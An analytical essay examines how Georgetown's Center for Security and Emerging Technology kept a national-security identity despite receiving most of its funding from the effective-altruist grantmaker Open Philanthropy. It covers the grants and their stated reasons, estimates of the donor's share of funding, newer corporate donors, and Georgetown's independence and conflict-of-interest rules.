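# How Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology kept a security identity despite effective-altruist funding

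## What CSET is and why its funding raises a question

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, D.C. Its researchers study what artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing and biotechnology mean for national and international security. They write mainly for congressional staff, military leaders, and government officials who decide which technologies the United States should buy, fund or keep from its rivals. CSET opened in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker close to effective altruism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, and part of it prioritizes preventing catastrophes from AI.

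CSET has always described its work in terms of security. Its early mission statement, which the influence-tracking database LittleSis reproduces, promised research on "the security impacts of emerging technologies" and nonpartisan analysis for the policy community. The wording has changed little since. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) says its staff "serve as trusted advisors to the national security community". CSET's security identity consists of this self-description and officials' acceptance of it.

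### What the center does

A think tank cannot make rules or spend public money, so it has influence only if officials read its work, believe it and come back with more questions. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, recalled in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* that as a government officer he had made high-stakes decisions about new technologies, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted. He meant CSET to provide both to his former colleagues.

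Helen Toner, who now directs the center, explained in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that besides publishing research, staff seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. Government reports are often classified and hard to share, so officials value public research they can send to a colleague as a web link.

A project on the Chinese military shows the whole sequence. CSET researchers gathered nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the People's Liberation Army and used language models to sort through the text. The largest contracts had gone to state-owned enterprises, but most of the awards had gone to private companies and universities outside the traditional defense sector. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the report as an exclusive in 2025. CSET then built a conference around it, with the chairman of the House committee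 on China as keynote speaker, and credits the work with informing congressional oversight of chip exports. Simpler products can matter as much. CSET also produced a short explainer on the difference between generative AI, large language models and foundation models. Toner told ChinaTalk that an agency choosing terms for an influential policy document had said the explainer directly shaped its policy. Both stories come from CSET, which has an interest in telling them, but they show what it counts as success.

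CSET began with three streams of research: how countries compare in AI science and industry, how talent and knowledge move between them, and how AI interacts with other strategic technologies. It now has seven teams, which cover national-security uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, AI governance, the technical workforce, data tools, and the methods that other countries, above all China, use to gain a technological edge. *Outpaced* (2026), which is typical of CSET's work for defense officials, examines the federal process for approving new software and why it keeps secure systems from reaching troops quickly. That subject is far from existential risk. A workshop CSET held in 2025 on AI systems that automate AI research was closer to it, and CSET named the frontier of AI as one of its four priorities for 2026.

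The center is large for its field. The Washington Post's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2019) put the opening staff at about 15, with plans for 35. In an interview CSET excerpted in autumn 2025, Toner referred to "the whole 50-person team". She remembers people's surprise in the early days that anyone would want a whole organization for this subject: "Like, four people?" In late 2025, Rob Wiblin, a host at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group that grew out of effective altruism, introduced CSET as possibly the most influential think tank in its area. Wiblin is a sympathetic source, but ChinaTalk's host, who approaches the subject from China policy, also gave CSET his only "Think Tank of the Year" award in 2022.

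### The funder and the movement

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI is one of its many interests, along with global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. That range is typical of effective altruism, which starts from a general question that leads to very different causes. Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped launch the movement, put the question in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) as how to do the most good possible with the resources we have. His own example of an answer is donating to carefully vetted charities that save lives.

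Other effective altruists give more weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They reason that even a small chance of such a loss deserves a great deal of money and attention, and many of them think advanced AI could cause it. This is the part of the movement that matters for CSET, since Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), the public page for the founding grant, lists CSET under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The later grants, in 2021, were for general support, which pays for an organization's work as a whole rather than a named project.

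### Why the connection can cost trust

Security officials have had reason to discount the movement's concerns, which seemed beside the point to them. Toner told ChinaTalk that when she began working on the subject, around 2017, people in AI gave technical reasons why the United States and China were not in an AI race. The national-security agencies were reorganizing around competition with China in general, of which AI was one small part, and to them these arguments were "irrelevant noise". An analyst who used the same vocabulary could expect to be dismissed too.

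The funder also disagreed with many of the officials CSET would advise. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that key national security policymaking communities were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make the risks from AI much worse. This is a respectable position, which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had argued before. But an official who read the grant page might reasonably wonder whether a CSET paper on Chinese computer chips was meant to inform him or to change his mind.

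Legislators have worried more about whose interests the money serves. Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reported critics' fears that people funded by Open Philanthropy would draw Congress away from AI's present harms and toward rules that protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive. In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the article in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) as part of his investigation into outside organizations that pay the salaries of AI staff in federal agencies. A long history in defense evidently did not protect RAND, a far older think tank, from similar trouble. Politico reported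 in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that RAND faced growing scrutiny, some of it internal, over more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

By 2026 the name "effective altruism" had itself become a liability. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported in September that leading voices in the Trump administration had begun to attack the movement. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast its followers as the enemy, and the Department of War posted that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism". Hostility also came from the left. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the *New Republic*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

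None of this can explain choices that people made in 2019. The Washington Post's launch story named Moskovitz and Tuna and estimated Moskovitz's fortune, but did not mention effective altruism. One story is thin evidence, but it suggests that the label neither helped nor hurt much with the public at the time. If CSET's founders avoided the label on purpose, they more likely worried that officials would find it strange than that it would invite a political attack.

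### A short chronology

Open Philanthropy made the founding grant in January 2019, and Georgetown announced the new center on February 28. Matheny, its first director, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

Matheny went to the Biden White House in March 2021, and Dewey Murdick, who had led CSET's data science from the start, took over as director. Open Philanthropy made two further grants that year, of $8 million in January and about $39 million in August.

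Press scrutiny began in earnest with Bordelon's article in October 2023, and Cruz's investigation followed in 2024. Scrutiny continued in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cited government records about a CSET researcher whom Matheny had brought into the White House.

Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had been at CSET since its founding, became interim executive director on September 2, 2025 (CSET, 2025). She still had the interim title when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, and became permanent director that June. A former employee of the funder was therefore in charge a few months before the administration's campaign against effective altruism.

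### Three ways to read the distance

CSET's funding from Open Philanthropy was public from the start. Georgetown University named the donor and the $55 million in its launch announcement. On the same day, Open Philanthropy published its own notice, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019), which linked to the full grant page explaining its reasons. CSET's staff had reviewed that page before it was published. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists donors by size, with Open Philanthropy alone in the top band, for gifts of $10 million or more. The remaining dispute is over how far CSET shared the funder's view of AI, and whether it kept quiet about the part it shared.

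One possibility is strategic distance, in which CSET's leaders shared the aims behind effective-altruist ideas but kept the ideas and labels out of view because showing them would have reduced their influence. If so, the reasons that founders and funder gave one another in private, or in places read mostly by sympathizers, should differ from the reasons they gave officials. Research on catastrophic risk should also appear under other names, perhaps as work on the reliability of weapons or the danger of accidental war.

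The alternative is substantive distance, meaning that CSET's questions, beliefs or conclusions differed from its funder's, whatever labels either used. If so, some of its findings should have been unwelcome to Open Philanthropy, and its agenda should have followed officials' questions even when they led away from catastrophic risk. CSET says its research topics come partly from the questions of policymakers and other leaders, and partly from gaps that its own staff notice.

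Both could be true, since people in an organization can disagree. Toner told ChinaTalk that she has her "feet in two worlds". She comes from the AI safety community, but most of her team is not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AI as capable as humans across the board is coming soon and will change everything. If the distance was of both kinds, there should be a visible split, perhaps between leaders and analysts, between research teams, or between 2019 and later years. Without such a split, "both" is too easy an answer, because almost any mixture of evidence would fit it.

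Much of the evidence fits both readings. People disguising their concerns would use security vocabulary, and so would people who simply work on security. Independence does not settle much either. Open Philanthropy wanted policymakers to be well informed about AI over the long run, which gave it good reason to fund analysts whom officials trust and to let officials' questions guide them. An agenda that follows those questions is therefore weaker evidence of substantive distance from the funder than it first appears. A finding that went against something the funder cared about would be better evidence, and several would be stronger still, particularly if CSET has no house view, an official position that an organization expects its researchers to share. Every paper in which CSET openly discussed catastrophic risk under its own name makes a strategy of concealment harder to believe.

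## What Open Philanthropy paid for, why, and on what terms

Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $105 million in four grants, one in 2019 and three in 2021, and published a page about each. Luke Muehlhauser, now the funder's program director for AI governance, handled the three from its program on risks from advanced AI. The other came from its biosecurity program.

| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
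|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launching CSET |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| 2021 | $3,330,000 | Three years | A project on dual-use research in the biosciences |
| **Total** | **$105,250,000** | | |

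Published totals differ because they combine the grants in different ways. In August 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, but no single grant is that size. The general support grant from that month and the biosecurity grant total $42.25 million, so CSET was evidently counting both. Including the $8 million that Open Philanthropy had added in January, the increase for the year was $50.25 million, which matches the "more than $50 million" in EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a wiki entry by effective altruists.

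Under their stated terms, both large grants would have ended in 2024. But CSET described the combined money as funding for 2019 to 2025, and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that it would sustain the center through 2025. Spread evenly over those seven years, the money comes to about $15 million a year.

### Why a funder worried about AI paid for security research

On the page for the founding grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected growing demands for government action if AI research kept moving quickly. Large funding decisions or new regulations could then greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, in ways that depended on details nobody could foresee in 2019. So Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have good advice when those decisions came, and did not ask CSET to promote a particular policy.

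Its complaint that security officials thought too much about technological superiority followed Richard Danzig's argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank. Danzig accepted that the US military had compelling reasons to seek technological superiority, but he denied that superiority is the same as security. Superiority is usually justified as a deterrent, because an enemy who knows that American weapons are better is less likely to attack. But deterrence does not prevent accidents, because they are not deliberate.

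Danzig expected complex, opaque and novel technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system and can't be found in any single part. His example was the First World War. Superiority also tends not to last, because new technologies spread quickly, and Danzig thought the countries acquiring them would probably care less about safety and spend less on it. Pursuing superiority would therefore increase the danger of accidents, including accidents abroad with effects at home, such as the release of a pathogen. He saw no way to eliminate this danger or even estimate it reliably, and he had little faith in keeping humans in the loop. He wanted the military to plan for accidents as well as attacks, to design systems so that failures would do less damage, and to work with its opponents on shared controls, reporting systems and treaties.

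Open Philanthropy applied this to advanced AI. It counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks. Its examples of emergent effects were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. Officials who took these dangers seriously could reduce them, so a think tank they trusted was a way to reduce the risk from AI.

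Danzig and Open Philanthropy had somewhat different concerns. He was writing about technologies that militaries were already pursuing, including synthetic biology, while the funder had in mind the long-term effects of much more capable AI. But their concerns overlapped enough that someone who feared an AI catastrophe could raise the danger of accidents with a general without disguising anything. Danzig, a former Navy secretary, had already raised it, citing experience with nuclear weapons and aviation. Outreach paid for by Open Philanthropy helped the argument reach officials, as did CNAS's launch of the report in June 2018 with a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and staff from two government research agencies, one of which Matheny led before CSET.

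The Hewlett Foundation, which was interested in cybersecurity, also paid for work on accidents, as Open Philanthropy did. Its entry for a $2 million grant in November 2019, *Georgetown University*, lists accident risk in cyber operations among the four subjects of CSET's new CyberAI program. CSET may have proposed the subject itself.

The weak point in the funder's case is the assumption that well-informed officials will worry more about accidents, since good information about a rival can just as easily encourage them to try to stay ahead. In its annual report, CSET (2023) credits its research on chip supply chains with identifying ways to limit China's access to the technology, which is useful to a government that wants superiority. Such limits might also slow a race and leave more time for safety, so the subject of the research alone does not show whether it served the funder's purpose.

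Open Philanthropy cared about who gave the advice as well as what it covered. It expected the founding team to be "safety-conscious" and described Matheny as unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies. It also believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, which is close to a definition of effective altruism. After confidential conversations about him with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, it concluded that he combined this outlook with strong government experience "to a unique degree". This is the best evidence in the grant documents for reading the center's distance from effective altruism as strategic, since the funder valued Matheny both for sharing its outlook and for having credentials that officials would respect. But Open Philanthropy published that judgment under its own name, which it would be unlikely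 to do if it wanted to hide the connection.

The size of the founding grant reflects Open Philanthropy's "hits-based" giving, which accepts that many grants will fail for the sake of a few large successes. Open Philanthropy called CSET an excellent bet, and the best chance it could expect for some time to fill an important gap. A new center also needed a long commitment. The funder had few other places to put the money, as it recalled in Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In 2016 it had estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, with effects at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, would arrive within 20 years, but the field of AI safety was so young that there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome.

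### The reservations, and Matheny's departure

Open Philanthropy also published its doubts. It thought the benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice about them. It noted that new organizations tend to meet unanticipated problems. In 2019 it also worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might prompt heavy government involvement, especially regulation, before anyone knew how to do it well, but it trusted CSET to be careful. That worry fits poorly with the later charge that the funder's network was pushing Congress toward rules that would protect the leading companies, though Open Philanthropy's views may have changed by 2023.

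Open Philanthropy's most specific reservation was about Matheny, whose leadership was a substantial part of the case for the grant. It wrote that if he left, it would need to reconsider both its support for CSET's plans and its alignment with them. Matheny left in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support five months later.

Open Philanthropy's page for the August grant is a few sentences long and mentions neither Matheny nor his successor, Murdick, so the funder's reasons for continuing can only be inferred. Its promise to reconsider had left it free to continue. It could now judge two and a half years of work, whereas in 2019 it had only a founding team and a plan to go on. Murdick had worked at the same intelligence research agency as Matheny, and Toner, the funder's former analyst, was still at CSET. Matheny's new job could also count as a success, since one of CSET's stated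 goals was to prepare people for key roles in policy.

The renewal shows that Open Philanthropy no longer needed Matheny in charge to support CSET. That counts against the crudest version of strategic distance, in which the center served the funder's aims only because one sympathetic man ran it. Open Philanthropy may still have cared what CSET's leaders believed, but with Murdick and Toner in place, it had little reason to fear a sudden change of direction.

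### What the funder expected of the people it paid

Muehlhauser explained the reasons for the grants more fully in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), starting with a precedent. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations were funding a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

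Muehlhauser offered this only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, but the case clearly resembles CSET's. Foundations paid for technical work on a security problem, legislators found the work useful, and the resulting law reduced the risk of catastrophe.

With AI, however, Muehlhauser did not know which laws to hope for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative, and he used arithmetic to explain why it deters funders. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant instead has a 20% chance of producing 100 units of benefit,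 a 20% chance of producing 100 units of harm and a 60% chance of doing nothing, its expected value is (0.2 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 0, and the funder should spend its money elsewhere.

Good advice is appealing because it should help whichever policy turns out to be right. Muehlhauser put the CSET grants in this category, along with grants to the Wilson Center in Washington, which ran AI seminars for congressional and executive-branch staff. He said the advice should cover topics such as competition between great powers. The work he listed as helpful included Danzig's report, CSET's newsletter and data-driven studies of semiconductor supply chains.

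He also wrote that Open Philanthropy would fund work on more immediate issues, whether or not the grantee had any interest in transformative AI, as long as the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. He acknowledged that few people in AI governance shared his focus, and he found this understandable because the subject was speculative and beyond most institutions' planning horizon. Under these terms, CSET's analysts did not have to profess any belief about AI to keep their funding, or present ordinary security research to the funder as more ambitious than it was.

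Founders Pledge, an effective-altruist charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, also recommended CSET, one of four organizations it chose in a report on safeguarding the long-term future. The evidence in its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* is modest. CSET researchers had taken part in workshops while the Defense Department was drafting its ethical principles for AI, and the supporting documents listed two of them as consultants. Founders Pledge had found no in-depth analysis of the principles' value or of CSET's part in them. It relied mainly on Matheny's record and on the judgment of Open Philanthropy, which had also given grants to Founders Pledge, so the recommendation was hardly independent.

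The same page includes short messages from CSET's leaders, which offer a small test of whether they spoke differently to sympathizers. Toner wrote that the United States must put democratic values "front and center" on AI. Matheny wrote that emerging technologies would bring profound benefits and new risks, and that technologists and policymakers did not always consider the details of each other's work. Neither mentioned existential risk, and both could have said the same things to a congressional committee. However, a public web page is unlikely to reveal private reasons.

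### What general support frees a center from, and what the donor keeps

Foundations often pay for a defined piece of work. Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a typical grant to CSET of $250,000, from November 2023 to February 2025, for meetings and research on the federal government's use of generative AI to improve citizens' well-being and address social and environmental problems. Researchers on such a grant have a fixed subject and 15 months to study it, and someone must find more funding before the money runs out.

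Long general support removes much of this pressure. In CSET's 2021 announcement, Murdick said it let researchers pursue the most important topics without tying themselves to short-term deliverables. He told The Hoya that they could spend enough time on a problem to reach insights not easily available elsewhere. General support also suits shared services that no single project would pay for. By the end of 2023, CSET's translators had translated 510 foreign documents into English, mostly from Chinese, and released 192 to the public. The funding also let the center choose subjects before officials were asking about them. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its paper on the importance of AI chips came out a year before semiconductor shortages became front-page news.

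The funding still came with conditions. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that Open Philanthropy could trust the center to pursue the mission stated in the letters of the grant agreement. Open Philanthropy's public pages do not reproduce those letters, but they record a preference for work on security and AI in both general support grants. The biosecurity money was an ordinary project grant from a different program, with a different grant investigator. It paid for a study of the extent and risks of dual-use research, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good.

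A donor who gives general support can influence a center without assigning topics or reading drafts, because it can refuse the next grant. Staff who know that one funder pays most of their salaries may avoid work it would dislike, or hire people it would approve of, without being asked. A five-year grant weakens this pressure at first, but the pressure grows toward the end, when the center needs a renewal. Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy used this power to steer CSET, but staff who adjusted their choices this way would leave little evidence.

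The 2021 renewal suggests what the funder rewarded. CSET called it a vote of confidence in its work and its policy outcomes. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk", and that the new one validated a model that was starting to affect policy. Both accounts come from the recipient, but if they are right, CSET earned its renewal by being useful to officials, and the funder's power strengthened its security identity.

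### Open Philanthropy's share of the money

A donor's power when a grant is up for renewal depends on how easily other donors could replace its money. CSET lists donors by funding band, not exact amount, so the table below gives a rough estimate of what donors other than Open Philanthropy gave. It multiplies the number of those donors in each band by the band's lower and upper limits.

| Band | Other donors | Least they could have given | Most they could have given |
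|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 to $9,999,999 | 6 | $6.0 million | $60.0 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 1 | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 6 | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | 10 | $0.15 million | $2.0 million |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | 6 | $0.015 million | $0.09 million |
| **Total** | **29** | **about $7.9 million** | **about $66 million** |

Open Philanthropy's share is between about 61% and about 93%. The low figure, 105.25 ÷ (105.25 + 66.1), applies if every other donor gave the most its band allows, and the high figure, 105.25 ÷ (105.25 + 7.9), applies if each gave the least.

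This assumes that the bands cover all gifts since 2019, but CSET does not state the period. It also assumes that Open Philanthropy gave nothing beyond the four grants, and any later grant would raise its share. CSET's lists are also not fully consistent. Forterra, a defense company, is in the $2,500 to $14,999 band, but the annual report for 2025 lists its gifts in that year alone as $15,000 or more.

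Other records narrow the range. After its first $2 million, the Hewlett Foundation gave CyberAI $3 million in 2022 and later made two smaller grants to CSET as a whole. Its total of about $5.6 million is well above the $1 million minimum for its band, which lowers the top of the range to about 89%. CSET's 2023 list gave the upper limit of the same band as $6 million. If none of the six donors now in the band has passed that figure, all donors other than Open Philanthropy have together given at most about $42 million, and Open Philanthropy's share is at least 71%. Its share is therefore probably between 70% and 90%, more than ordinary fundraising could have replaced at short notice.

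### The search for other donors

In CSET's 2023 annual report, Murdick promised that the center would diversify its funding in the coming year. CSET listed 13 donors at the time, with Open Philanthropy alone in the band for gifts of $100 million or more. The same calculation for that list gives Open Philanthropy a share of 82% to 96%. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) listed 20 donors, and its website listed 30 by autumn 2026. But since the 2024 report, CSET has labeled the top band "$10,000,000+", so the list still shows that Open Philanthropy is the largest donor but no longer shows that it has given more than ten times as much as anyone else.

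Open Philanthropy's published grants to CSET stop in 2021, and it is not on CSET's list of gifts for 2025, the year the money was due to run out. The list names 13 donors, two of whom gave $1 million or more: Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. CSET lists gifts in bands, and the minimums for all 13 donors add up to about $2.45 million, roughly a sixth of Open Philanthropy's yearly average. The true total may be several times higher, because the top band has no upper limit. CSET may also have had money left from 2021, and it may not count payments on older grants as new gifts.

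The list therefore does not prove that Open Philanthropy withdrew. If it did, the reason was not a loss of interest in the field. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, the funder wrote that it expected its giving in this area to keep growing that year. It also planned to spend more staff time looking for critical gaps itself, and it may no longer see a well-known center with 29 other donors as a critical gap.

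Some evidence suggests that money was tighter at CSET, but none of it is conclusive. CSET had 63 full-time staff in 2023 and about 50 by autumn 2025. The Hewlett Foundation, which had once given about $1 million a year, in October 2024 gave $275,000 for a single year. Toner used the 2025 change of leadership to review CSET's strategy.

CSET now also sells memberships in a program called CSET Forum to companies, foundations and individuals. It promises members early access to its reports and, at the higher levels, private briefings and dinners with its executive director. It tells businesses that its research can inform their own strategy. A chipmaker, for example, could benefit a good deal from an early look at a paper on export controls. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, hoped that CSET's advice would be good for the world and had no obvious use for it as a customer.

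Several of the newer donors have a commercial stake in what CSET studies. Nvidia sells the chips whose export to China the center analyzes. Google and Microsoft develop AI that Congress may regulate, and Leidos and Scale AI sell technology to the military. The Frontier Model Forum, whose AI Safety Fund is another donor, is an industry body of leading AI developers. The Musk Foundation had given between $1 million and $6 million by 2023, and Elon Musk's companies include an AI developer and a major space contractor. A company may want a particular contract or rule, whereas Open Philanthropy was mostly interested in how officials thought about AI, although Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic.

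Nvidia has given less than $15,000, too little to make a center of 50 people very grateful. Google.org's gift matters more because it was worth at least $1 million and came in the year when the main grants were due to run out.

So far, corporate money has not kept CSET away from awkward subjects. In 2024, the year Microsoft and Google Research first appeared on its donor list, CSET published a study of how American technology companies' business ties to China might affect their decisions in a conflict. Sam Bresnick, who wrote the study, then testified on the subject before a Senate subcommittee. In 2025 another CSET researcher appeared in a CNBC documentary about how the United States came to depend on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Two cases don't prove that corporate money has no influence, and a donor who dislikes such work can decline to give again.

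The wider list of donors probably helps CSET's standing among security officials. They are familiar with defense contractors and with Danzig, whose argument helped to justify the center and who is now one of its smaller donors. But Open Philanthropy's grants will make up most of the center's total funding for years. If the other donors have given between $12 million and $42 million so far, and now start giving $15 million a year, which was Open Philanthropy's average, they would still need four to six more years to match what it has already given.

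## What Georgetown lent as host, and the rules on independence

Open Philanthropy made the founding grant to Georgetown University, not to CSET itself. It could instead have paid for a new nonprofit with its own board, bank account and lawyers. The new center had one very large donor, but Georgetown employed its staff and gave it a name much older than the donor, along with rules the donor had not written.

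### Who is responsible for what

CSET's researchers are Georgetown employees. Under Georgetown's *Financial Conflicts of Interest Policy*, all employees "owe their primary professional responsibility to Georgetown University". But the university does not guarantee their pay. The Hoya reported that CSET relies on outside organizations for its funding, so researchers' salaries depend on continued donations.

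It is less clear who appoints CSET's director. CSET announced Toner's appointment in 2025 without saying who had made it, though Joel Hellman, dean of the Walsh School, endorsed her in the announcement. The provost, who ranks above Hellman, has "direct responsibility" for the school, according to *The Provost and Executive Vice President for the Main Campus*, a page of Georgetown's faculty handbook. The formal choice therefore seems to be the university's. However, Georgetown's conflict-of-interest policy doesn't stop a donor from tying its support to a particular leader, as Open Philanthropy had partly done with Matheny, and the university has less freedom to choose a director if the center's budget may depend on the choice.

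Georgetown also receives the money. CSET said that Open Philanthropy completed its agreements for the 2021 increase with "university officials". Even someone giving $50 must use Georgetown's general donation form, scroll to "Other" and type in the center's name.

Georgetown University's standard terms on publication favor the researcher. Its *Legal Considerations when reviewing and negotiating an award* treats the freedom to publish results as a matter of principle. A sponsor can have a limited time to read a manuscript, but only to ask Georgetown to remove the sponsor's confidential information or delay publication while the sponsor protects its intellectual property. Georgetown also has a legal reason to protect the freedom to publish. US export controls exempt fundamental research, but the exemption does not cover work that a sponsor has restricted from publication.

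If CSET's grant agreements follow the standard terms, Open Philanthropy would have almost no grounds for requesting changes to a paper about Chinese chip factories, because the paper would contain few of the foundation's trade secrets.

### What the Walsh School added

Georgetown University said at the launch that it had won the center over several other top-25 universities, and attributed this to its role in Washington policymaking and its commitment to the ethical side of policy. Matheny mentioned the students and faculty, the tradition of public service, and the many alumni who work in policy. The Walsh School has long prepared students for careers in diplomacy and intelligence. An official who studied there may be more willing to open a report with Georgetown's name on it than one from an unknown nonprofit funded from San Francisco.

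Georgetown's location in Washington mattered for similar reasons. Stanford or MIT could probably have offered more computer scientists, but researchers there would have had to fly in to brief a Senate office.

The school also supplied labor. By late 2021, more than 70 of its students had worked as research assistants on CSET's first 120 or so reports, Murdick told The Hoya. A nonprofit could hire interns, but it would not have a school full of students who already intended to work in government. Involving students also suited the funder, Open Philanthropy, which listed preparing them for key policy roles among the center's goals.

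Hellman presented CSET's work as part of the school's traditional mission. At the launch he said that new technologies had for centuries defined "the very nature of security risks and opportunities", and that AI could reshape the global order. In 2021 he called the Walsh School the country's oldest school of international affairs and said its mission was to understand the forces that shape that order. CSET, he said, had helped it "fulfill the historic mission of our school". He told The Hoya that the school was "kind of designed" to think about what drives changes in global security.

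His argument does not depend on effective altruism. If technology changes the balance of power, a school that studies the balance of power should study technology, whether or not AI might cause a catastrophe. CSET could therefore honestly give officials a reason for its existence that did not depend on its funder's reasons.

But Hellman was hardly neutral. He also told The Hoya that the school badly needed the kind of capacity CSET brought, which donors were paying for. Georgetown had competed with other universities for the center and would not have wanted to lose it. The university could protect researchers from a donor, but it also had its own reasons to keep the donor happy.

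The focus on ethics that Georgetown contributed seems to have faded. In its launch announcement, the university said that the ethical implications of new technology in international security would be a key focus for CSET, and that the center would become part of a wider Georgetown initiative on technology and society. In the short description attached to its 2025 announcement, CSET mentioned security, data and decision-makers but not ethics.

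### The funding policy, rule by rule

Under its published funding policy, which is about a page long, CSET accepts money only from donors who share its interest in security and emerging technology and "respect our commitment to intellectual independence". The policy gives staff a basis for turning away a donor who openly wants control, but a polite donor with strong views about AI could easily meet its conditions.

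The policy lists policymakers' questions and staff initiative as sources of research topics, but not donors, so staff can refuse a donor who wants to dictate a topic. A donor can still get a subject studied by paying for a project, as the Rockefeller Foundation did with government use of generative AI. The policy also doesn't affect whom a donor chooses to fund. Someone who already worries about AI accidents will tend to notice gaps in the research on them, so a funder that picks such a person to lead a center does not need to suggest topics. The policy cannot remove the pressure of an approaching grant renewal either.

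CSET says that it does not advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions. This rules out the most familiar kind of bought influence, in which a donor pays a think tank to campaign for a bill. However, CSET's publications may include a researcher's "assessment of actions that would promote security interests". To a congressional aide, an assessment that a certain export control would promote American security looks much like a recommendation to adopt it. The rule also does not limit research and briefings, through which Open Philanthropy hoped to inform officials.

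Georgetown's conflict-of-interest policy is the most detailed of the rules and the only one with a formal enforcement system. It distinguishes between conduct the university ordinarily forbids, conduct it allows after review, and conduct an employee need only disclose. A conflict of interest officer can order a researcher to sell shares, change a research plan or leave a project. A committee of seven hears appeals, and only the university's president can overrule it.

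The policy addresses personal gain. Suppose one CSET researcher owns $6,000 of Nvidia stock and leads an externally funded study of AI chips. Her shares exceed the $5,000 threshold for such research, so she must disclose them, and the officer must decide whether they could significantly affect her work. A colleague owns no shares, but his whole salary comes from an Open Philanthropy grant. He has nothing to disclose, because Georgetown pays him and the policy excludes pay from Georgetown. Yet he could lose his job if the grant ended, while she might lose a few hundred dollars if Nvidia's share price fell.

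The gift rule also covers only personal gifts. A researcher ordinarily may not accept more than $100 a year from a sponsor of her work, but she may solicit donations "in any amount" on the university's behalf. She would need prior approval to earn more than $10,000 a year consulting for a foundation that was also paying for her research, because the policy's definition of a business includes charitable organizations. Georgetown warns faculty in general terms to guard their objectivity against obligations to sponsors, but it has no procedure for the ordinary case of a researcher who simply wants the sponsor to keep paying.

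CSET also keeps its own internal register of interests, which covers more than money. Employees must tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships and material interests that may overlap with their work, and CSET re-evaluates the entries biannually and whenever a project begins. An unpaid seat on a company's board would belong in the register, and a close tie to a donor might too. This should catch conflicts that a researcher has overlooked or would rather not mention. But because the register is internal and Georgetown keeps its own disclosure forms strictly confidential, outsiders cannot check whether managers act on what they learn. Nor would anyone register a sincere belief about the dangers of AI, even if that belief is why a donor admires a researcher.

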